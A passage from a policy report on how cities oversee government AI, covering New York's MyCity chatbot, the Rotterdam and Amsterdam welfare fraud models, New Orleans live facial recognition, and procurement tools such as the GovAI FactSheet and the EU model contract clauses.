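The better method depends on why those questions were missing. Leaving out spam would be fair, but leaving out residents who got no answer would hide a failure. The New York City Comptroller did not publish the raw counts or explain the difference between the two totals. Both methods also rely on city staff to judge which answers were accurate, and the staff did not count answers they thought had "room for improvement". The auditors had reason to doubt those judgements, because the city's August report recorded no inconsistent answers and the auditors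 easily produced some.

The feedback figures are weaker. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 70 people clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Fifty of them, or 71%, were unhappy. The city's figure of 2.25% probably comes from dividing the same 50 complaints by the total number of questions, which counts everyone who clicked nothing as satisfied. The 71% covers only people who chose to respond, and people may be more likely to click a button when an answer annoys them. If each rating concerned one question, users rated only about 3% of questions, and the true share of bad answers could be almost anything from 2% to 99%. A random sample of a few hundred conversations, judged by someone outside the technology office, would have been much more informative.

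Comptroller Brad Lander had run for mayor in 2025 and published the audit in the last days of Adams's term, so he had a political interest in the subject. However, the report includes the city's full reply, and the audit's central complaint, about missing documents, does not depend on Lander's opinion of the mayor.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A spokesperson told The Markup that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the journalists' reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice and only after a change of mayor and a $12 billion budget gap. By July, Mamdani's government had begun to embrace AI, according to City & State.

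### Rotterdam: a fraud score for 30,000 people

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to estimate which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were likely to be committing fraud. City officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that the consultancy Accenture built the system.

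PS News (2023) reported that the model was trained on 12,707 past investigations. It looked for combinations of characteristics that were more common among people whose investigations had found something wrong. Each year, the city gave it hundreds of details about every recipient, including their address, mental health history and hobbies, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

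The model scored people using many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might check whether a person was under 30 and then whether they had moved recently, and raise or lower the score slightly depending on the answers. The model added up the results of all the trees to get the final score. Because each characteristic could affect the results of many trees, and do so in combination with others, a caseworker could not tell from a score what had caused it.

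This method has a weakness even if the software works perfectly, because the model could only learn from people the city had already investigated. If investigators had looked harder at one group in the past, they would have found more problems there, and the model would have learned to send them back to the same group.

The city's main safeguard was that a person, not the model, decided whether to open an investigation. But recipients could not tell that a score had played a part, so they could not challenge it. In 2021, Rotterdam's local court of audit criticised this secrecy and the risk of bias, and the city suspended the model after about four years of use.

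Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates European governments, and WIRED magazine later obtained the model through freedom of information law. City officials also sent them the training data by accident. With both, the reporters could rebuild the system, test it on profiles they had created and see how changing one characteristic affected the score. They found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender, according to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The headline of Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) summarized the lesson for recipients as better learning Dutch and being a man. Ethnicity was not an input, but the model did use information about a person's Dutch language skills, which can stand in for ethnicity.

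Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who reviewed the system for the journalists, described it as essentially "random guessing", according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). This is compatible with the finding of discrimination, because a model can be no better than chance at detecting fraud and still treat groups unfairly. Suppose that 5% of men and 5% of women on welfare have made false claims. A model flags 100 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, and investigators find false claims by five of the men and ten of the women. In both groups, 5% of the people flagged made false claims, the same rate that random selection would have produced. However, 190 honest women face an investigation, compared with 95 honest men.

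The reporters' tests show how the score responded to different profiles, but not how many people the city investigated because of a biased score, since officials made the final choice. The system scored tens of thousands of people, and the city investigated some of them. Feathers overstated this by writing that the city had used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people.

Being investigated was still a serious matter. Reporters from Vers Beton, a local publication, helped trace people the model had flagged. One was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother whom the city had investigated repeatedly.

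### Amsterdam: a model designed to be fair

Amsterdam's welfare officials tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Their model, Smart Check, scored new applications rather than everyone already receiving benefits. It used 15 data points instead of hundreds, and excluded gender, age and nationality.

The city also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that staff could understand. It calculates a separate contribution for each piece of information about an applicant and adds them up, so an employee can see, for instance, that an applicant's assets raised the score and their housing situation lowered it. This makes a single result easier to explain, but it does not guarantee that the model treats groups equally, because income or housing can differ between groups.

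The city tested the model for bias before using it, comparing how often it flagged people from different groups even though their applications were in order. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists age, country of birth and nationality among the characteristics the city examined. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose a city had investigated 50 migrants and 50 other people, and found problems in 30 of the migrants' cases and 10 of the others. If background made no difference, it would have found problems in 20 cases from each group. The standard method calculates the weight of each case by dividing the expected number by the actual one.

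| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, problem found | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Migrants, no problem found | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| Others, problem found | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Others, no problem found | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

After weighting, both groups have the same rate of problems, 40%, so the model is less likely to treat signs of migration as signs of risk. The revised model looked much fairer in Amsterdam's tests. But reweighting balances only past cases, and future applicants may differ from earlier ones, so it cannot ensure that the model will make equal numbers of mistakes about both groups. Correcting for one characteristic can also create a difference in another.

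Amsterdam also discussed its plans with the city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council was sharply critical, and its members doubted that the city should use an algorithm to look for suspicious applicants at all. A bias test cannot settle that question, and the city went ahead despite their objections.

The live pilot in 2023 gave worse results than the tests. The model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the bias had partly changed direction. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The Pulitzer Center, which published the investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, wrote that the city found its system "still not fair and effective". Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project later that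 year.

### Did oversight work in Amsterdam?

Amsterdam can reasonably present Smart Check as a success for oversight. Officials set goals for the model, ran a limited pilot and stopped when it failed. They did so within months, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years. They also let reporters examine the model. A city without such a pilot might still be using the model and citing its encouraging earlier test results.

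The opposite reading is that the project failed despite great care. The developers removed sensitive characteristics, chose an understandable model, tested it, corrected it and consulted outsiders, and the result was still biased. Few municipalities could put in as much effort. If this model could not be made fair, a small town that buys a fraud score from a vendor has little reason to expect better. The Participation Council could add that it had objected before the city tried the model on real applicants.

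Both readings fit the facts, because one concerns the decision to stop and the other the attempt to build. The second goes too far if it means that no fair model is possible, since one pilot over a few months cannot establish that, and differences between small groups can be partly due to chance. The city did not need to prove that fairness was impossible to justify stopping, because the model did no better than caseworkers and so offered little in return for the risk.

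The first reading is also limited because the people who stopped Smart Check worked for the city that had built it, and no outside body forced them to run the pilot or act on its results. Amsterdam's officials were willing to abandon their own project, but other cities cannot count on that. Stopping the model also returned the work to people who may be biased themselves, as happens when employers drop hiring software.

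### New Orleans: live facial recognition without a contract

Police usually use facial recognition to identify an unknown person in a photo. Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera against a watch list and sends an alert when it finds a possible match. New Orleans is the first American city known to have a live network, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

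Project NOLA, a New Orleans nonprofit founded by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. About 200 of them can recognise faces. Lagarde added these after a local woman left the group $87,000. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to police officers' phones. The city did not build or buy the system, pays Project NOLA nothing and has no formal contract with it, so none of the checks that come with a purchase applied.

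The New Orleans City Council banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local newsroom revealed that the police had used it despite denying this for years (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*, 2020). In 2022 the council allowed it again with restrictions. An early draft of the ordinance required police to get a judge's approval for each search, but the council removed that requirement after judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough. The council then passed the ordinance 6–0 (The Lens, *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

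The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed how far practice had moved from those rules.

| What the 2022 ordinance required | What happened with the live alerts |
|---|---|
| Police may search only for specific suspects in violent crimes | Cameras scanned everyone who passed; at least four people arrested faced only nonviolent charges |
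| Trained examiners at a state centre compare a still image, and at least two must agree on a match | Software sent possible matches straight to officers' phones |
| Police report their searches to the council | None of the cases appeared in the police's reports to the council |

In one 2024 case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde pictures of the suspect from a city camera. Lagarde used clothing-recognition software to find better footage of the man, then facial recognition to suggest a name. The detective checked the name against photos on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted the police, who arrested him. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the facial recognition.

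That omission matters to defendants, who cannot question a match they do not know about. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, said that Project NOLA, as a private group, also did not have to hand over information about its matches. The police knew little about the equipment involved. Some officers had installed an app made by Dahua, a Chinese company whose products federal agencies may not buy, and Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick said she had not known who made it. In an ordinary purchasing review, the city would probably have asked who the maker was.

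Some officials argued that the police had not broken the ordinance because they were only receiving tips. The district attorney, Jason Williams, compared Lagarde to a neighbour who sees a crime through the window and reports it. That comparison fits tips Lagarde sends on his own initiative, but not the stolen phone case, in which a detective asked for help and supplied the pictures. Police said Lagarde sometimes exaggerated his cameras' role.

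The ordinance's official route had contributed to only one arrest since October 2022, and investigators complained that it was slow. Project NOLA claimed that its facial recognition cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests. Nobody can verify that number or work out how many people the cameras misidentified, because neither the city nor the group published a full list. Officers therefore had a strong reason to prefer the unofficial route, and the council lacked the information to judge whether its rules were too strict.

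### What happened after the pause

A police captain flagged the alerts as a possible problem during a review, and Kirkpatrick paused them in April 2025. The Washington Post published its findings in May, but its reporters had been requesting public records about the alerts since February, so their requests may have prompted the review.

The council then considered changing the law to fit the practice. Two members proposed an ordinance to expand police use of facial recognition, and critics asked for safeguards such as audit logs and a minimum confidence level for matches, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*. The council postponed the vote several times. One of the sponsors, Oliver Thomas, withdrew the proposal in August 2025, and his mayoral campaign said it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans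 delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

The pause was only partial. Project NOLA kept sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, and Lagarde said in December that he still sent New Orleans police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that, after meetings with police leaders, the group also restored the department's remote access to its ordinary camera feeds, while the automatic face alerts remained off.

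Emails obtained by a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, suggest that officers also continued to request searches. According to Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, they were still sending Lagarde photos in November 2025 so that he could find suspects with facial recognition. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the technology. He presumes the practice continued after November but acknowledges he has no proof, since Wollenweber has received no later records.

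The police department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. If that is right, the ordinance's limits and reporting duties do not apply to the searches that officers can most easily request. Wollenweber also found videos of suspects in online folders that anyone could open, and cameras with predictable passwords. He could find no process for deciding who goes on the watch list. Lagarde says he requires a case number for each police request. Building owners can, he says, switch off the cameras if they lose trust in him, but the people being scanned cannot.

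Kirkpatrick wants New Orleans to run its own network, arguing that the city cannot rely on a private business to control privacy. An undated draft of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would let officers use the technology to locate people in certain cases, such as when there is a warrant for their arrest. A public system would at least be subject to records laws and the council's budget. The American Civil Liberties Union fears that state or federal authorities could take over such a system, especially for immigration enforcement.

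The council still relies on police reports to oversee new technology. In August 2026 it unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). But the facial recognition reports omitted every case the journalists found. The council could miss undeclared drone flights in the same way unless someone compares the new reports with flight records.

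### Who found each failure

| System | In use from | Who brought the problem to light | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot | September 2023 | Journalists, after about six months; later the comptroller | Asked it questions |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | 2017 | Local court of audit, after about four years; later journalists | Examined internal records; rebuilt the model |
| Smart Check | April 2023 | City staff, within months | Measured the results of a pilot |
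| New Orleans live alerts | Early 2023 | Journalists and a police captain, after about two years | Compared police, court and social media records; reviewed police practice |

Differences in access explain much of the delay. Reporters could test the MyCity chatbot without the city's help, because anyone could type in a question and compare the answer with the law. People outside Rotterdam's administration had no such way to check a fraud score. The New Orleans alerts were harder to find than the chatbot's errors but easier than Rotterdam's bias, because Lagarde boasted about arrests on Facebook and reporters could check his posts against police reports.

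The people affected could not easily discover these failures. A landlord who believed the chatbot's advice would not know it was wrong. Welfare recipients in Rotterdam did not know they had been singled out because of a score, and defendants in New Orleans could not learn about the facial recognition from most police reports.

Cities also differed in how fast they acted once a problem was found. Amsterdam's officials stopped their model soon after seeing the pilot's results, and Rotterdam suspended its model in the same year as the critical audit. New York kept its chatbot for almost two years after reporters published its errors, and even expanded it. In Amsterdam and Rotterdam, the city controlled the tool, and a specific official could switch it off. New York's mayor could also have switched off the chatbot, but had publicly promised to make it the best in the world. New Orleans did not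 own the cameras its officers used, so it could not switch them off. It could have ordered officers to stop using them, but according to Wollenweber, it never did.

### Why the known failures come from a few cities

Unlike most towns, these four cities have people who can investigate how their governments use AI. New York City has an elected comptroller with a large audit staff and several newsrooms that cover city government. Rotterdam and Amsterdam have active courts of audit. In New Orleans, a small nonprofit newsroom called The Lens spent a year on *Neighborhoods Watched*, reviewing thousands of documents about police surveillance, and a national newspaper later took up the subject.

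Case reports can give a very misleading picture of where AI systems fail if failures are more likely to be discovered in some places than in others. Suppose that 100 large cities and 1,000 small towns each use one AI system, and that a fifth of the systems fail in both groups. If auditors and journalists discover half the failures in the large cities but only 2% of those in the small towns, they will find 10 of the 20 failures in the cities and 4 of the 200 in the towns.

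| | Large cities | Small towns |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 20 | 200 |
| Failures that become public | 10 | 4 |

Large cities and small towns have identical failure rates, and small towns account for 200 of the 220 failures. A reader of the news would see only 14 failures, ten of them in large cities, and might wrongly conclude that large cities are worse at managing AI.

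The record is also skewed toward cities that disclose their systems. Lighthouse Reports and its partners asked Rotterdam and other authorities for their welfare algorithms, but only Rotterdam agreed to share its model, while others cited privacy and intellectual property, according to Global Voices. Amsterdam also chose to disclose its algorithm. As a result, journalists have tested these two cities' welfare models more thoroughly than those of any other Dutch city. A municipality that refused may have a better model or a much worse one, but refusing protects it from bad publicity either way. Officials elsewhere could easily draw the wrong conclusion that they should refuse too.

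Similar systems appear to have been used in places that attract less attention. Project NOLA charges local governments from Florida to Colorado for connecting cameras to its network, and Lagarde told the Post that he had experimented with facial recognition in Mississippi. Stanley mentions three small jurisdictions that had installed a few live facial recognition cameras, apparently because local officials thought this was normal. Two quickly backed away when they learned how unusual it was.

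Published cases also over-represent newsworthy failures. Reporters are more likely to cover a fraud model that discriminates than a permit tool that is slightly worse than the clerk it replaced, although the permit tool may affect more people. They have even less reason to cover a tool that works. To learn which kind of city manages AI best, researchers would have to pick systems at random, including some in small towns, test them all in the same way and publish every result.

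## Comparing the mechanisms that coordinate governments

Governments coordinate through peer networks, shared contract terms, shared services and guidance, and duties imposed by higher levels of government. These mechanisms can help a small town without auditors or a newsroom learn from other governments, and can also require it to act. They have produced many documents, but there are far fewer recorded cases of a city rejecting a product, getting better terms or changing a system because of them.

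### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Staff in other governments had the same problem, so San José called a meeting that November. About 50 agencies took part, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. A vendor can easily ignore one city's questions, but ignoring the same questions from hundreds of customers is riskier.

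By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, and San José's council had voted unanimously to turn it into an independent nonprofit, as Andrews reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (2026). The United States has about 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so even if each agency were a separate local government, the coalition would include only about 2% of them. It covers a much larger share of the population. In March 2024 its roughly 150 member agencies already represented more than 100 million people, according to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024).

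The coalition published that guide with templates that any government may copy. A council can adopt the template AI policy, which sets up a review of AI purchases. The AI FactSheet contains 23 questions for vendors about their product, including how they trained and tested it. The standard vendor agreement is a contract addendum with ten provisions on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight and audits. It binds a vendor only if a government attaches it to a contract and the vendor signs.

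While preparing the FactSheet, the GovAI Coalition told member agencies that formally adopting its templates was optional. Vendors that join its registry, by contrast, pledge to complete a FactSheet for every AI system they intend to sell to governments. Vendors can also join the coalition, but it excludes them from activities that may involve procurement.

The templates save a small municipality drafting time but still require skilled work. Under the guide, legal, purchasing and IT staff are expected to adapt the vendor agreement, and a chief AI officer or equivalent to judge the FactSheets. A township with a manager and two clerks may have nobody who can do either job.

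### What vendors disclose, and what they refuse

More than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet, according to Kuehnert and colleagues, but vendors have been slower to fill it in. The coalition aimed to collect 200 completed FactSheets by March 2025, but the researchers had 39 to study in October 2025. Two of the researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed, using a published scale for transparency in government AI.

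Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those named or alluded to a measure. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. No vendor used a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products even when both gave figures.

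The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Vendors feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain the vendors' answers. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, where a company that reports a high error rate could look worse than a rival that reports nothing.

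One city privacy specialist described a better experience, in which a vendor trusted the city enough to give an imperfect answer and then worked with the city to improve the system. This is some evidence that the FactSheet can lead to changes, but it comes from one anonymous employee, and the researchers do not explain what changed.

Johnson and colleagues found in their interviews that other vendors refused to complete FactSheets at all, citing intellectual property. A shared questionnaire gives officials a reason to reject a product, but they also need the power to do so, which depends on their city's rules. The IT director who turned down a product over "proprietary" performance data worked in a city that required AI reviews, while some reviewers elsewhere could only advise.

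San José gives its reviewers a formal role in AI purchasing. According to Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, the city's privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly. For high-risk purchases, it does an impact assessment, requires a FactSheet, and has privacy and cybersecurity staff review the answers. The city does this with existing staff and no separate budget. Kim and Kesari recommend the model to states, but they don't describe any purchase that it stopped or changed.

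The FactSheet may be most useful for starting a conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest that it help governments share how past purchases turned out. That would suit small towns, because a clerk who cannot interpret an accuracy figure can still ask a neighbouring town whether the product worked. The researchers volunteered in the coalition during the study, which makes their criticism of its main document more credible.

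### From Amsterdam's contract clauses to the EU's

Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms in 2018. The European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) built on them, adding requirements from the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. The Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other systems, and a commentary. Using the clauses is voluntary. They are not a complete contract, so a city has to attach them to an agreement that covers price, liability and other matters.

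The invented county could not get error rates from its vendor or test its fraud score. The table shows what it could have demanded if it were in the EU and had bought the score under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025).

| County's problem | What the clauses provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor calls its error rates proprietary | Technical documents with test results, accuracy for particular groups and possible discriminatory effects | The county must write the required level of accuracy into a blank annex |
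| Nobody has tested the score on local applicants | Tests in the county's own environment before delivery, if it asks; an audit once a year | The county pays the auditor |
| An update changes how the score works | For a substantial modification, a new conformity assessment, updated documents and the right to another audit | The vendor does the assessment and need not give advance notice |
| An applicant asks what part the score played | Help with an explanation, including technical details that the county may pass on | This clause is optional |

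The audit clause is the strongest of these. The county could send an independent auditor to interview the vendor's staff and visit its offices, and could publish the conclusions. If the auditor found a breach, the vendor would have to fix it by a reasonable deadline or be in default. The county would have to pay the vendor's reasonable costs for taking part, unless the audit revealed that the vendor had broken its obligations. The vendor could not suspend its duties because of a dispute over that payment.

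The clauses on changes are weaker. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the clauses or changes the system's intended purpose. The vendor would probably decide first whether an update met that test, and the county could not insist on keeping the old version. Because the county bought its software in 2022 as a product without AI, it would have had no obvious reason to attach AI clauses to the contract. The clauses can cover algorithms that do not count as AI, but a buyer has to think of that before signing.

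Albert Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in procurement law, considers the clauses an "empty regulatory shell". His *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* points out that the annexes on accuracy and security are blank or nearly so. Only a few highly skilled buyers could fill them in well, and those buyers probably need the template least. If the county left the accuracy annex empty, its auditor could measure the error rate but would have no agreed figure to hold the vendor to.

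Sanchez-Graells also warned in 2023 that the light version has no default clauses on audits or registration. A city that decides its fraud score is not high-risk could therefore choose the light version and lose the audit right it most needs. The criticism is less convincing for the clauses on information, because a city that has set no threshold is still better off receiving test results by group than receiving nothing.

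The text of the clauses has spread from one city to an EU template and then to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, which lists them for buyers elsewhere alongside Australian and American models. There is much less evidence that cities sign contracts containing them. The Commission published its clauses without figures on their use. Wall writes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that they are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards", but this is one lawyer's impression and concerns contracts between companies. A published audit that led a vendor to correct its system would be far better evidence.

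### What governments get by buying together

American state contracts contain few terms of this kind. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were standard boilerplate. About 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. That 2.4% is roughly 90 provisions, so at least about 125 of the 215 contracts had none on fairness and accountability.

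These contracts matter to cities because local governments can often buy on terms that a state has negotiated. In another dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts, over four-fifths came through one cooperative purchasing programme, NASPO ValuePoint, in which a lead state runs the competition and other governments use the resulting contracts. A small town can therefore get a lawful contract without running its own bidding process, but that contract will also omit anything the lead state forgot to ask for. Such omissions can last for years, since the average contract in the dataset ran for seven.

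Kim and Kesari argue that better clauses in Michigan's contract for its unemployment system could have exposed the system's errors, which led to more than 34,000 people being wrongly accused of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The contract had no meaningful provisions for bias tests or independent audits. Their argument is plausible, but an audit right would have helped only if Michigan had used it.

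Joint buying has produced some concessions from vendors. California negotiated a 50% discount on Anthropic's Claude assistant, with training and technical support, through a state portal that local agencies can also use, as Maxwell reported in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (2026). In the City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026), the vendor Madison AI agreed to let other bodies use the same contract. Because both terms can also bring the vendor new customers, they do not show that a vendor would agree as readily to publish its error rates.

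Even the US federal government meets resistance when it sets terms for AI, so a town that demands unusual terms on its own cannot expect an easier negotiation. The General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, drafted a standard AI clause in 2026. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, called it too broad and warned that it could discourage contractors from using AI. By August the agency had revised the draft, adding protections for government data, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) considered it substantially improved.

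Many cities also have few alternative suppliers. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of British councils, described their market as "a very small number of specialist providers", and digital managers at several councils said suppliers did not respond to requests for new features. A joint refusal to buy is a weak threat if every council needs the product and only two companies sell it.

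Advocates disagree about how much cities should demand of AI vendors. The AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* calls for binding conditions, with the right to reject or void a contract if a vendor cannot meet them. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. The better approach depends on whether the city can do without the product. It can do without a new chatbot more easily than its benefits software, so it needs to make its demands of the benefits vendor well before that contract expires.

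### Shared services and guidance

Governments can share the people or tools that do the work instead of sharing text. The Dutch national register, for example, spares municipalities from building their own websites. This makes describing an algorithm cheaper, but the register does not test algorithms.

The Dutch interior ministry also maintains an algorithm framework (*Algoritmekader*), a website that gathers legal requirements and practical measures for government algorithms. *Verkennend onderzoek naar algoritme en AI governance in de praktijk*, an exploratory study by the Dutch research institute TNO, refers to the framework's measures on internal supervision and on dividing responsibility for algorithms. A small municipality can consult the framework for free, but still needs someone with time to apply it. The Utrecht audit found that the city did not consistently follow its own guidelines,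 which suggests that better guidance alone would not change much.

Every Dutch municipality belongs to the Association of Netherlands Municipalities, so the association can reach those that would not join a voluntary network. It writes standard purchasing terms for municipal IT, which saves a small town from hiring a lawyer to draft its own. Like the framework, however, it does not inspect systems or penalise municipalities that ignore its advice.

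Pooled reviewers could fill part of that gap. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, brings together experts to advise on difficult choices in particular algorithms, and publishes the advice so that others can reuse it. One case, which drew on Rotterdam's model, concerned which characteristics a city may use to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The advice appeared in 2023, two years after Rotterdam suspended the model, but it could still help another municipality avoid building something similar.

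Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted someone else to vet AI systems, for instance through a certification scheme. The cost of an audit makes this attractive. Suppose the invented county, which pays $60,000 a year for its benefits software, could hire an auditor for $20,000. That would be hard to justify for six caseworkers, but if 20 counties with the same software shared the bill, each would pay $1,000.

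However, if the county intended to publish the results, the other 19 counties would have a reason to wait for it to pay. A state agency or an association that charges all its members could avoid this problem. The counties would still need to check some local results, because a score that works for applicants in one county may fail in a county with more seasonal workers. A shared reviewer could do the expensive technical work once and give each county a short test to run on its own cases.

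The newest guidance for cities is a toolbox for mayors and city managers, which the United Nations' telecommunications agency and urban programme launched on 4 November 2026. *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes the toolbox, which sets out eight steps, starting with defining the public problem before choosing a technology. Its "traffic light" system recommends light safeguards for tasks such as transcription. For uses such as welfare and housing, it recommends human rights assessments, independent reviews and consultation.

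The toolbox also addresses how human oversight fails in practice. Officials need enough understanding and time to question a system's output, and the authority to reject it. Cities should also give residents a human contact and a way to use essential services without a computer. The invented county could use this advice without buying anything, for example by telling caseworkers that they may pay a claim on time despite a high score. But no city has to follow the toolbox, and because it is only a month old, it is too early to expect evidence that it has changed a decision.

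Shared services can also supply AI itself. A United Nations technology programme worked with eThekwini, the South African municipality that includes Durban, on a tool that finds rooftops in aerial images. The programme reports that the tool mapped more than 1.5 million building footprints in about 72 hours instead of months. This example shows that pooled expertise can give a municipality a working product, but it is not evidence about oversight.

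### Duties imposed from above

A legal duty applies to every government within its scope, including those that would never join a network. Texas requires its local governments to adopt a code of ethics for AI, and the AI Act will require European cities to assess, register and monitor high-risk systems. Some duties bind only the level of government that wrote them. Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, for example, has state bodies evaluate a vendor's transparency, bias testing and training data during procurement, but does not require towns to do the same.

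Some duties take a small municipality much more work than others. If the invented county knew which systems it had, it could file a yearly list in an afternoon. An impact assessment could take weeks, and a town without specialists might pay a consultant to write one that nobody reads. A state could limit this burden by requiring assessments only for uses that affect matters such as benefits, housing or liberty, and by providing reviewers when it imposes the duty.

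Reporting duties have a mixed record. New York City requires agencies to report their tools, and its list has grown, although nobody has fully verified it. Britain's compulsory standard for central government produced few records in its first year. Neither duty requires an agency to change a tool it has reported.

Outside audits have a better record than peer networks of influencing decisions about particular systems. Rotterdam's welfare model is the most likely example. Regulators can also give orders, as Italy's did in Trento. These auditors and regulators had legal powers that peer networks lack, but they used them on only a few cities.

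Conditions on funding can be as effective as a legal order. A state could offer grants for benefits software only to counties that let an independent reviewer test it. Such conditions work only on governments that want the money, and they can favour places with staff to write applications. Governments can also use them to weaken oversight. The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws directed federal officials to make states ineligible for part of a broadband fund if they have AI laws the officials consider onerous.

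### Local freedom or uniform duties

Amsterdam's contract clauses are the best example of what cities can achieve when they are free to set their own rules. The city wrote them three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and they became the basis of a template for public buyers across the EU. If Amsterdam had waited for national or European rules, the Commission would have had one fewer working model to copy. San José's FactSheet, which grew out of the city's frustration with vendors, also spread to hundreds of agencies.

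Freedom also lets places reach different conclusions about what to accept. Somerville banned face surveillance, while New Orleans allowed it with restrictions. Lawmakers writing a uniform rule in 2019 would have had to choose between those positions with little experience of either. In a related argument, Kim and Kesari urge the federal government not to override state efforts on AI.

But local experiments help other places only if somebody records the results and others can use them. Amsterdam and San José have specialists whom most municipalities lack, and a contract clause doesn't help residents of a small town whose council has never heard of it. Local freedom also gives cities little power over vendors. If one city demands error rates by age and nationality, a company can refuse and sell to another city, unless a law requires every customer in that market to make the same demand.

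The best evidence for uniform duties comes from the Dutch courts of audit, which used their legal powers to uncover dozens of algorithms that Rotterdam had not registered voluntarily. National law requires every municipality to have or share such a body, so local politicians cannot refuse to create one or abolish it. Small municipalities may still give their auditors too little money to examine AI.

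Uniform duties can fail too. A weak definition creates the same gap everywhere it applies. Quebec's rule, for example, covers only decisions made exclusively by a computer. A duty without enforcement can produce paperwork that reassures people without good reason. Sanchez-Graells would go beyond model clauses and have an independent authority approve government purchases of AI. Cities would then no longer judge their own projects, but having one office review every purchase could delay harmless tools for months.

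Much of the disagreement is about whether a higher government sets a minimum or a maximum for local rules. A minimum duty to disclose systems and allow audits leaves a city free to demand more or to ban a tool, while a law that overrides local rules does not. The Texas law combines elements of both, requiring notice when people deal with an AI system and overriding local rules on the use of AI. Minimum duties make most sense for things a city cannot secure alone, such as information from vendors and an outside auditor's right of access. The case for local choice is stronger for decisions about whether to use a tool at all.

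### Which gaps each mechanism can close

In the table, "evidence" means the mechanism has a documented effect on the gap, even a small one. "Plausible" means it could help, but the case for it rests on its design. "None" means there is no evidence and the mechanism is not designed to close that gap. Duties from above include those a city council imposes on its own agencies.

| Oversight gap | Peer networks | Shared contract terms | Shared services and guidance | Duties from above |
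|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the system | Plausible: councils can adopt template policies | Plausible: a contract can create duties where no law does | None: guidance does not bind anyone | Evidence: Washington State's law covers local agencies' facial recognition |
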